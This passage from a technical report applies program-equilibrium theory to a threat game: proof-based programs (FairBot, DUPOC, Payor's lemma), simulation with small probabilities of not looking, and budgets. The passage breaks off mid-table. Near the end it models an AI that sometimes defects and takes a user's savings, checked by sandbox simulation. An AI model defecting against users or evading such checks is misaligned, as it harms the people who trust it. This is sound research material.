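3. Suppose that Lizzi has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that Joanna received nothing is therefore 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half. In that case Joanna goes to A, so Lizzi expects to lose more than 1 by going to B and goes to A instead.
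4. The same argument applies to Joanna after one message, then to Lizzi after two, and so on without end.

If one message in a hundred gets lost, the computers exchange about a hundred messages on average, and both players still go to A (author's calculation). If it had been common knowledge that the chef was at B, they could both have gone there and received 2 each.

The failure comes from acting on confirmations. If Joanna's computer sends no replies, Lizzi can go to B whenever the chef is there, and Joanna can go whenever she receives the message. Lizzi then expects 2(1 − ε) − 4ε from going to B, which is positive as long as fewer than a third of messages get lost (author's own working). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet explain the difference with common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge. Something is common p-belief when both players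 believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that they both believe it, and so on. With one message and no replies, a high enough p allows them to meet at B. A target that publishes its rule and responds the same way whether or not receipt is confirmed is in a similar position.

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the mail game shows less than it seems to. He discusses a closely related puzzle in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only by messengers who may not get through. Lederman thinks it would be bizarre for the generals to hold back after seventeen messages, and he cites experiments in which many people act after a few. He attributes the paradox to the assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are rational, and he gives models in which rational players without this common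 knowledge do coordinate. His argument is convincing for generals but less reassuring for programs that can read one another's code, because they come closer to having the common knowledge that the paradox requires. The mail game's basic lesson is also still in use, and *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) proves a version for networks, in which distance along a bottleneck path replaces the number of messages.

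### What reading the code changes

The equilibrium in which the target is ready to refuse is fragile in the base game because conceding weakly dominates refusing, meaning it is never worse for the target and sometimes better.

In the program game, the threatener can also submit a program that threatens only targets that would concede. The table compares it with the two programs that ignore the code they read (author's own working).

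| Threatener's program | Target always concedes | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Always threatens | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Always refrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatens only if the target would concede | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

The last row shows that conceding no longer dominates. The program that reads does at least as well as either of the others against both targets. If these were the only programs available, a sensible threatener would choose it, and a target that expected this would refuse, so deterrence would very likely work.

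However, the target could also submit a program that concedes only to the program that always threatens. This avoids the loss of 10, but it gives the threatener a reason to ignore the target's code, because the threatener gains 4 by always threatening and nothing by reading the code first. These two programs form a program equilibrium in which the target gets −4 (author's own working).

The benefit of disclosure also depends on whether the threatener can tell a refusing program from a conceding one. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's code. A designer decides how that distribution depends on the actual program. If that distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are back in the base game. A target therefore gains nothing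 by publishing thousands of lines of code if they leave the threatener with the same belief as a conceding target's code would. Conceding is then weakly dominant again (author's own working).

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that the advantage of committing first disappears if the second player observes the commitment with even slight noise. This could happen in the threat game too (author's own working). Suppose the threatener mistakes a refusing program for a conceding one, or the reverse, with probability ε. If the threatener acts on what it reads, a refusing target expects −10ε and a conceding one −4(1 − ε), so refusing is better when ε is below about 29%. But a threatener that is already certain the target will concede will assume it has misread any program that appears to refuse, and will threaten anyway. The target then does better to concede, which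 confirms the threatener's belief.

In the threat game, noise removes the assurance that committing first will bring about the good outcome. That outcome is still possible, because it is an equilibrium for the threatener to refrain and the target to be ready to refuse, even when the threatener sees nothing (author's own working). *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomised strategies. If players may randomise, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. An experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied the quality of the signal in a similar game and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Noise is probably a less serious danger to a target than a threatener with a firm prior belief that targets give in, for instance one that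 has seen many supposedly resolute targets do so.

### Programs that check for an exact copy

The early papers showed that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable when both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In the version that Oesterheld describes on AXRP, each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Two copies of the program give each other $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither player gains by switching.

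A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself never has to predict what its opponent will do, which makes it easy to analyse but fragile. Oesterheld points out that one extra space would stop two such programs from cooperating. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in one of them instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce identical text unless they agree on it beforehand.

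Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponents' code for a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway. A target's code could likewise contain the words "never concede" in a comment that doesn't affect what the code does.

The two players in the threat game have different roles, so they would have to agree on a pair of texts. For example, the threatener's program could refrain if the target's text exactly matches an agreed refusal program, and threaten otherwise. The target then has reason to use the agreed text. But if its refusal program contains a stray space, the threatener threatens, the target refuses, and the payoffs are −1 and −10 (author's own working). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators both want to settle on a text, but a threatener that hopes for a payoff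 of 4 has no interest in helping the target avoid this kind of mistake. A refusal rule needs to work with threateners that judge it by what it does, however it is worded. Programs can do this by proving things about each other or by running each other.

### The folk theorem

Exact comparison can support many outcomes besides cooperation. Tennenholtz used it to prove a folk theorem for program games, similar to those for repeated games. According to the summary in Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), any individually rational play, including randomised play, can be an equilibrium even if the players meet only once. Play is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did.

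In the threat game, the threatener can secure 0 by refraining. The target can secure −4 by conceding, since the worst that can then happen is that it has to pay. Neither can secure more. A target that refuses holds the threatener to 0, and a threatener that threatens holds the target to −4. The proof uses these responses as punishments (author's own working, following the general argument):

1. Choose any outcome that gives the threatener at least 0 and the target at least −4.
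2. Write a program for each player that performs its part of the outcome if the other player's text is exactly as agreed. If it is not, the threatener's program threatens and the target's program refuses.
3. A threatener that submits a different program meets refusal and gets at most 0. A target that does so meets a threat and gets at most −4. Neither gains, so the agreed programs form a program equilibrium.
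4. Conversely, no equilibrium can give the threatener less than 0 or the target less than −4, because the player who got less could switch to always refraining or always conceding.

In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) prove a similar theorem for players who choose an action for each action the other might take. In their proof too, each player does its part if the other does, and otherwise chooses whatever hurts the other most. They don't use randomisation, so they avoid the question of how one program could verify another's random draws.

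Without randomisation, the only possible equilibrium payoffs in the threat game are 0, 0, where the threatener refrains, and 4, −4, where it threatens and the target concedes. A refused threat cannot be an equilibrium because it leaves the threatener with −1. With randomisation, all the average payoffs on the line between 0, 0 and 4, −4 are also possible in equilibrium. For example, the players could settle on programs in which the threatener threatens half the time and the target always concedes, which gives average payoffs of 2 and −2 (author's own working).

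The theorem also permits outcomes that are bad for both. If the threatener threatens 5 times in 11 and the target refuses 80% of those threats, the threatener gets 0 on average and the target gets −4, the same as if it always conceded. More than a third of encounters end with the threatener carrying out its threat. This can still be an equilibrium, since each program punishes any departure from the agreed text (author's own working). That is a reason to be wary of treating the theorem as a prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle", and it's hard to see how two hostile parties would agree on the exact texts that this equilibrium needs.

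Unfortunately, the equilibrium in which the threatener always threatens and the target always concedes does not depend on the exact text of either program. Neither program has to read the other, so a retyped line or an extra space makes no difference. Both "refrain, refuse" and "threaten, concede" therefore remain equilibria under full transparency.

There is some evidence that transparency influences which equilibrium players reach. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments using replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more become more common, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased cooperation. Transparency could similarly favour refusal in the threat game if most threateners read a target's code first, because they would threaten only the targets that concede. If most threateners threatened everyone, refusers would lose 10 each time and become rarer (author's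 own working).

Which equilibrium a single pair reaches depends largely on who commits first.

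## Writing code whose refusal can be proved

A target can commit first by publishing its code, but this helps only if the threatener can work out from the code that the target will refuse. No method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, rules out a general test for any property of what programs do, except trivial properties that all programs share or all lack. This is because, as in Rubinstein's argument about predicting whether programs stop, a target could run any supposed checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

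However, the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a designer can choose to write one whose behaviour is easy to prove. A target whose entire code is the instruction "refuse" will refuse, and anyone can prove this in a few lines. Such code is legible, meaning that readers can establish the behaviour they care about with the effort they are willing to spend. It is less clear whether a target can adapt its response to the threatener and remain legible. Most of what is known about this comes from research on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

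### FairBot and PrudentBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that search for proofs about their opponents before acting. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can stand for programs, statements and proofs, so arithmetic can express claims such as "this program cooperates with that one" or "this claim has a proof".

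Their simplest example, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Unlike a program that looks for an exact copy of itself, FairBot can cooperate with opponents whose code is written differently from its own.

When two FairBots meet, they cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it proves the statement. One might instead expect both programs to defect, because each must find a proof about the other and so both searches seem likely to fail. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question,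 and around 95% expected defection.

In symbols, □p means "p has a proof" and → means "implies". The theorem states that a system that proves □p → p also proves p. A proof of the theorem runs as follows, in the outline that Critch and colleagues give:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then p", or □Ψ → p.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove □Ψ → p, because that is what Ψ amounts to. It can also check the proof of Ψ and so prove □Ψ. Together these give a proof of p, so □Ψ → □p.
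3. By assumption, □p → p. Therefore □Ψ → p.
4. The system has now proved □Ψ → p, which is equivalent to Ψ. So Ψ has a proof, and by step 3, p follows.

If p is a contradiction, the theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Since a contradiction is never true, "if p is provable, then p is true" means that p is not provable, which is to say that the system is consistent. By the theorem, a system that proved this about itself would also prove p, and so would be inconsistent.

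To see how the theorem makes two FairBots cooperate, let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues call the argument a Löbian circle. PA proves each line:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. If □A and □B, then A and B. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → □A and □B. A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
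4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The argument would work equally well for other pairs of actions. The two programs cooperate because each is written to cooperate if it finds a proof and to defect if its search fails. They can use different formal systems, provided that each system can prove everything that some common system proves and the argument works in that common system.

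FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

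PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA to check that its opponent defects against a constant defector. FairBot, for example, defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. PA can prove that the defector defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot's search fails. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1, which is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with its own copy.

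### Proof budgets

FairBot and PrudentBot search through infinitely many proofs. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes such programs as consulting an oracle that determines whether a statement has a proof. A real program needs a proof budget, a maximum length for the proofs it searches.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, measuring length in characters. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with budget k. Suppose the formal system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. When checking a proof inside the system adds length only in proportion to the length of that proof, f has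 to grow faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because the argument has to include the number k, which takes only 30 binary digits for a budget of a billion. The rest of the argument hardly grows with k, so the whole argument fits within any large enough budget.

Critch and colleagues call FairBot with a budget DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". With large budgets, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD looks like the more cooperative design because it cooperates by default. If a CUPOD found a proof that its copy defects, it would defect too, so the claim "two CUPODs defect" is true if it has a short proof. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. In both pairings, the programs play the action that requires a proof instead of their default.

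The size of the budget matters even against the simplest opponents. A CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects does not fit. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, and Critch and colleagues note that opponents written in "spaghetti code" will miss out on its cooperation.

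Critch also shows how a program can handle opponents with longer code, by adding an allowance to its budget based on the length of the opponent's text. If checking a proof adds only proportional length, the allowance has to grow slightly faster than the text. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof within budget that the other will cooperate will then cooperate with each other when their budgets are large, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

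Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They suspected that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they will choose opposite actions, but the proof checker inside them might not treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 with a proof system that does. It has a symbol for each action and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Their argument has four steps:

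1. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping them throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together.
3. If both searches succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If both fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, since its proofs are sound. So both searches fail.

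DUPOC therefore exploits CUPOD at every budget, since both programs fall back on their defaults and only CUPOD's default is to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their framework in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long and took around two months. Versions of the AI model Claude wrote most of the code.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an error in the earlier work by Critch and colleagues, which describes a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise they labelled easy, Critch and colleagues answered that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. In formal logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate.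 A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem DIMCID finds such a proof. If specialists can misjudge a program this short, a threatener may also misjudge a target's code.

### Proofs in the threat game

Barasz and colleagues leave open how their approach extends to games where such programs could settle on more than one outcome. The threat game is one of these, since both "refrain, refuse" and "threaten, concede" are equilibria. The derivations below, which apply the theorems to the threat game, are this report's own.

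A threatener that searches for proofs also needs a default for when the search fails. A cautious threatener threatens only if it proves that the target will concede. An aggressive threatener threatens unless it proves that the target will refuse. Both search without limit in PA unless stated otherwise.

**A target that concedes when it proves a threat.** This target refuses by default and concedes only if it proves that the threatener will threaten. The rule sounds prudent, because the target pays only when the danger is certain. Suppose that it meets a cautious threatener. Let T be "the threatener threatens" and K be "the target concedes". PA then proves:

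1. □K → T, and □T → K, by reading the two programs.
2. □(T and K) → (T and K), as in the Löbian circle.
3. T and K, by Löb's theorem.

The threatener gets 4 and the target gets −4, even though the threatener's program refrains by default and the target's refuses by default. The two programs do not form a program equilibrium, because the target could do better by switching to a program that always refuses. "The target concedes" would then be false and have no proof, so the threatener would refrain and the target would get 0.

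The same theorem can produce deterrence if the proofs trigger the opposite actions. Suppose an aggressive threatener meets a target that refuses only when it proves that the threatener will refrain. The circular dependence between their proofs then leads the threatener to refrain and the target to refuse, and both get 0. But this target concedes to a program that always threatens, which gives threateners a reason to submit one.

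**A target that always refuses.** The proof that this target refuses takes a few lines and does not depend on the threatener's code. If the proof fits within an aggressive threatener's budget, the threatener finds it and refrains. Otherwise, it threatens and gets −1, while the target gets −10. The target is safe from a cautious threatener with any budget, because the threatener cannot prove the false claim that the target concedes. A designer who doesn't know which kind of threatener will read the code should plan for the aggressive one and keep the proof short.

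The proof can show that refusal is likely rather than certain. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least some probability, and an aggressive threatener could similarly search for a proof that the target refuses with more than 80% probability. A target that uses a random number to concede one time in ten would meet that threshold, provided that the threatener accepts the source of randomness.

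**A target with an exception for hopeless cases.** Refusing a threatener that threatens everyone gains the target nothing, so a designer might add an exception. Let U be "the threatener threatens every possible target". The target concedes if it finds a proof of U in PA, and refuses otherwise. Suppose that it meets an aggressive threatener that also reasons in PA:

1. This threatener refrains against a target that always refuses, so U is false.
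2. PA proves no false statements, so the target finds no proof of U and refuses.
3. To prove that the target will refuse, the threatener would have to prove that U has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this would also prove that PA is consistent.
4. PA cannot prove its own consistency. The threatener finds no proof of refusal and threatens.

The payoffs are −1 and −10. The target was going to refuse, and the threatener would have refrained if it could have proved this. The exception never came into play, but both would have got 0 if the designer had left it out.

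The outcome changes if the threatener reasons in PA+1:

1. PA can check the short proof that a constant refuser refuses. It therefore proves that this threatener refrains against a constant refuser, and so that U is false.
2. If PA also proved U, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out, so it proves that U has no proof.
3. The threatener has now proved that the target will refuse, and it refrains.

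Both get 0, but if the target searched for its exception in PA+1, the threatener would need to reason in an even stronger system. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes a similar complaint about cooperation based on Löb's theorem, that a slight difference in the strength of the players' reasoning can decide whether they cooperate. Here the failed search causes the problem, since an aggressive threatener reasoning in either system refrains against a constant refuser.

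The table gives the payoffs for all these targets, with the threatener's payoff first.

| Target | Cautious threatener | Aggressive threatener in PA | Aggressive threatener in PA+1 | Always threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −10 |
| Concedes only on proof of a threat | 4, −4 | −1, −10 | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Refuses only on proof of restraint | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
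| Concedes only on proof that the threatener threatens everyone | 0, 0 | −1, −10 | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |

The constant refuser does worst against a program that always threatens, but it is the only target here that makes such a program unprofitable. A threatener that picks its program after seeing the target's code could gain 4 from any of the others by always threatening.

### Failed searches within a budget

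With budgets, a long enough proof lets the threatener show that a search failed without using a stronger system. For any fixed length, PA can prove that no contradiction has a proof of that length or less, because this takes only a finite check. A threatener with a much larger budget than the target could therefore prove that the exception will not apply, and refrain from threatening.

Nobody knows how much larger the threatener's budget must be than the target's. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result that any proof that a contradiction can't be derived within n symbols must itself be at least n^ε symbols long, for some positive ε. It is an open question whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If one does, a threatener with roughly the target's budget might be able to follow the target's reasoning; otherwise it might need a far larger budget.

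They also show that no general rule guarantees a proof of failure within the same budget. Their counterexample is a program that looks for a proof of its own defection and cooperates if it finds one. The equivalent in the threat game is a target that searches for a proof, of length k or less, that it refuses. It concedes if it finds one and refuses otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then concede, making the proved statement false. So it always refuses, but no proof of its refusal has length k or less. An aggressive threatener with the same budget would threaten it and meet refusal (author's own working).

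PrudentBot has the same weakness when it has a budget. Duclaux and colleagues found that PrudentBot and DUPOC both cooperate if a proof that a search failed fits within that budget, and both defect if it doesn't. The same is true when PrudentBot faces its own copy. PrudentBot's extra check made it better than FairBot in theory, but its designer may not be able to tell what it will do in practice.

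### Keeping the proof short

A target's refusal rule should therefore avoid searching for proofs where it can. The list of harms that the target will never pay to prevent, proposed earlier, needs no such search. The program compares the demand with each entry and refuses if one matches. The comparison takes a fixed number of steps, and a reader can prove its result whether or not there is a match (author's own working).

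The same goes for exceptions. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is CUPOD's. DUPOC then has to prove that this search fails, and it is unknown whether DUPOC can do so within its budget. Comparing the two texts character by character would have given the same behaviour without this problem (author's own working).

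Some exceptions seem to need a proof, for example one for a threatener whose owners have lost control of it. The target's code can require the threatener to supply the proof, and concede only if the message contains a valid one. A threatener without a proof can then check its own message to confirm that the target will refuse, whereas proving that no proof exists anywhere might be impossible (author's own working). The designer should still ask whether the exception is worth having, because threateners will try to qualify for it.

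A rule can also behave correctly but be needlessly hard to understand. For example, a target modelled on DIMCID might refuse if it can prove "if I concede, the threatener threatens". By the argument that Duclaux and colleagues use for DIMCID, this target refuses every threatener if its budget is large enough (author's own working), although it appears to tailor its response to each one. The single instruction "refuse" produces the same behaviour, and proving that it does so doesn't require Löb's theorem.

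Long code can also make a refusal harder to prove. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about a program has to identify that program. Unused features and long lists of special cases therefore make a target harder to verify even if they never affect a refusal (author's own working). A designer could put the refusal rule in a small separate program, but the threatener would then need evidence that this program controls the response.

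Finally, the target should publish the proof along with its code. The agents in Critch and colleagues' paper look for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the proof's length. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10^30 strings of length 100. Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second if the search began with a ready-made proof.

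Proofs are easier to supply for a target that always refuses than for a DUPOC. A proof that two DUPOCs cooperate involves the code of both, so neither side can write it until it has seen the other's program. A proof that a target always refuses covers every possible threatener, so the target's designer can write it in advance and give the same file to everyone (author's own working). The proof should also show that the program stops within a given number of steps, since a target that is still computing when the deadline passes has not refused in any useful sense.

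The threatener doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because an invalid proof fails the check. Duclaux and colleagues rely on the same kind of check for the thousands of lines that AI models wrote for them. A reader must still confirm that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. Their results depend on ten definitions, such as what counts as a program and how to measure a proof, which they collected in one file for inspection. A target's designer would have to do something similar, because a valid proof that the program returns 1 is no use if 1 means "concede". This approach suits only code that people can reason about line by line, which excludes large neural networks.

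### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

The researcher James Payor found it unsatisfying that cooperation between programs should depend on Löb's theorem. He explains on his website that this seemed a poor model of how players make a choice. He looked for programs that cooperate when they can prove that, if they cooperate, their opponents will too.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the result behind this approach. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". The statement □x → x then says that the group will cooperate if there is a proof that it will, which Critch calls trustworthiness. Payor's lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, so is x. In words, a group that cooperates whenever it has proved itself trustworthy will cooperate. The proof has six lines:

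1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This applies line 1 to what is provable.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, so it is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

This proof doesn't need the self-referential sentence Ψ. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this approach makes proofs of group cooperation about three times more efficient, measured by length and complexity.

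The lemma could help the groups of targets discussed earlier, whose members a threatener cannot tell apart. Let x be "every target in the group refuses", and suppose that each target refuses if it proves □x → x. The lemma then shows that they all refuse, and a threatener that reads their code can follow the same six-line proof and refrain from threatening them (author's own working). The proof would be even shorter if the members could commit to refusing regardless of what the others did, but a member that expected the others to concede might be unwilling to make that commitment.

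Like Löb's theorem, the lemma applies whatever the outcome x is. If x is "the threatener threatens and the target concedes", and each program does its part in x when it proves □x → x, then the threatener will threaten and the target will concede. A target that always refuses is safe from such a threatener, because x can be proved false from the target's code. If the threatener could also prove □x → x, then x would be provable by Löb's theorem, and the proof system would be inconsistent (author's own working).

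Near the end of *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor writes that the core mechanism of his methods echoes Löb's theorem after all, and that he is now confused. He then uses the same methods to prove the theorem, with a "loop cutter", a component X that activates if it can prove that its activation would make some statement A true. Suppose that A is true if it has a proof. If X activates, its activation is provable, so A has a proof and is therefore true. This argument is the proof that X needs to activate, so X activates and A is true. In a later note, Payor wrote that his constructions seemed to have better foundations than those based on Löb's theorem, though he could not yet explain why.

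*Comparing Payor & Löb* suggests that Payor's lemma has a practical advantage because it seems easier to extend to reasoning with probabilities. That would suit the threat game, where the threatener needs to be only 80% sure of refusal and will seldom have a complete proof.

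## Letting the rival run the code

A threatener that has no proof of what the target will do can still run the target's program and see what it does. The threatener doesn't need to understand how the program works, so this method also suits large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of such networks.

If the target always refuses, the threatener needs to run the target's program only once. The threatener gives the program a threat and its own code as input, the program returns "refuse", and the threatener refrains from making the threat. But if the target's program also runs the threatener's, the two simulate each other forever.

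### A small chance of not looking

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple way to avoid endless simulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each run in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another run, and all the runs above it copy that move. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

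Let N be the expected number of runs in the chain, counting the outermost program. That program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain just like its own. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. If ε is 5%, the chain has 20 runs on average, 19 of them simulations. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, called this a little wasteful, because a smaller ε makes the programs go back and forth for longer to reach the same answer. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the runs.

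A larger ε saves time but gives the opponent more chances to defect unpunished. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. A player that always defects against his program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average of 1 + 3ε is no better than the 3 it would get by cooperating, as long as ε is at most 2/3. The same limit applies to a player that defects with probability q, because it gains q from its own defections and loses 3(1 − ε)q from the defections they provoke.

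In the threat game, the actions that such programs take without looking matter in much the same way as Rubinstein's defaults do for programs that never halt. Suppose that when the programs do look, the threatener runs the target and threatens if it concedes, while the target runs the threatener and concedes if it threatens. If their actions without looking are to refrain and to refuse, or to threaten and to concede, the programs always end up with those actions. If they are to threaten and to refuse, each program's answer depends on which program ends its chain of simulations by acting without looking. For small ε, the threatener threatens about half the time and the target, independently, refuses about half the time. The threatener therefore carries out its threat in about a quarter of encounters, and the average payoffs are about 0.75 and −3.5 (author's own working). A target that always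 refuses avoids this problem because it never runs the threatener's program.

### Programs that stop together

Oesterheld's program can run only one opponent. If it instead ran two with probability 1 − ε, each run would start 2(1 − ε) more on average, so the number of runs would tend to grow when ε was below one half. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of the program ever stopping would then be at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% when ε is 10%. This is a problem for a group of targets that each want to check that the others will refuse.

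Their better programs receive a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of their input. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts the numbers on the list before the first one smaller than ε. The count serves as its round in an imaginary repeated game.
2. If the count is zero, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, for each earlier round. To put a program in an earlier round, it cuts one or more numbers from the front of the list.
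4. It reads the whole record of simulated actions and then chooses its own.

All the runs stop at the same small number, however many players there are. The programs can also remember more than the last move, so they can punish whichever player defected first. The expected running time would be infinite for small ε if each program repeated every simulation from scratch, but storing the results makes it polynomial in 1/ε.

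Cooper and colleagues prove that if the players share one random list, these programs can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold it to. This result is close to Tennenholtz's folk theorem but doesn't rely on exact copies. In the threat game, it covers average payoffs such as 2, −2, but not 0, 0 or 4, −4, because each of those leaves one player with only what it could secure for itself. Simpler programs can sustain both of these outcomes. A constant refuser and a threatener that runs it can sustain 0, 0, and two programs that ignore each other can sustain 4, −4 (author's own working).

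Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations, while the real opponents use different ones. Its simulations show how an opponent tends to act, but not what the opponent will do this time. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who can split 30 gold pieces equally. A pirate who cheats the other two gets 14. The other two can enforce a fair split, which leaves everyone with 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. Since they detect cheating independently, they cannot count on acting together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that work by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game, provided they cannot punish one another by running forever.

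Another of their examples is closer to the threat game. One player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can keep all $6 or return $4. It is an equilibrium for the second player's program to always return $4, and for the first player's program to run it twice, on independent random numbers, and send the $3 only if it returns $4 both times. One run would not be enough, because the second player could then average $2.25 instead of $2 by keeping everything a quarter of the time (author's own working). The first player can run the second player's program as often as it likes because that program never runs any other player's program.

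A target that never simulates its opponents offers a threatener the same convenience. If the target randomises, the threatener can run it repeatedly to estimate how often it refuses. A target that refused exactly 80% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of refusing 14 times in a row, so a streak that long is fairly strong evidence that threatening is unprofitable (author's own working).

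### Paying to look

Running a program takes resources, so a threatener may decide not to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice considers entrusting her savings of $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice decides not to entrust the money to the AI.

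Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox. Walking away is still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Bobble has to defect occasionally in this equilibrium, because Alice would stop paying for simulations that always gave the same answer. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues show that if a player simulates only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. A lower price therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more simulation. In the example, it makes Bobble defect less often, while Alice simulates as often as before.

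The threat game gains one row if the threatener can pay a cost c to look (author's own working).

| | Target concedes | Target refuses |
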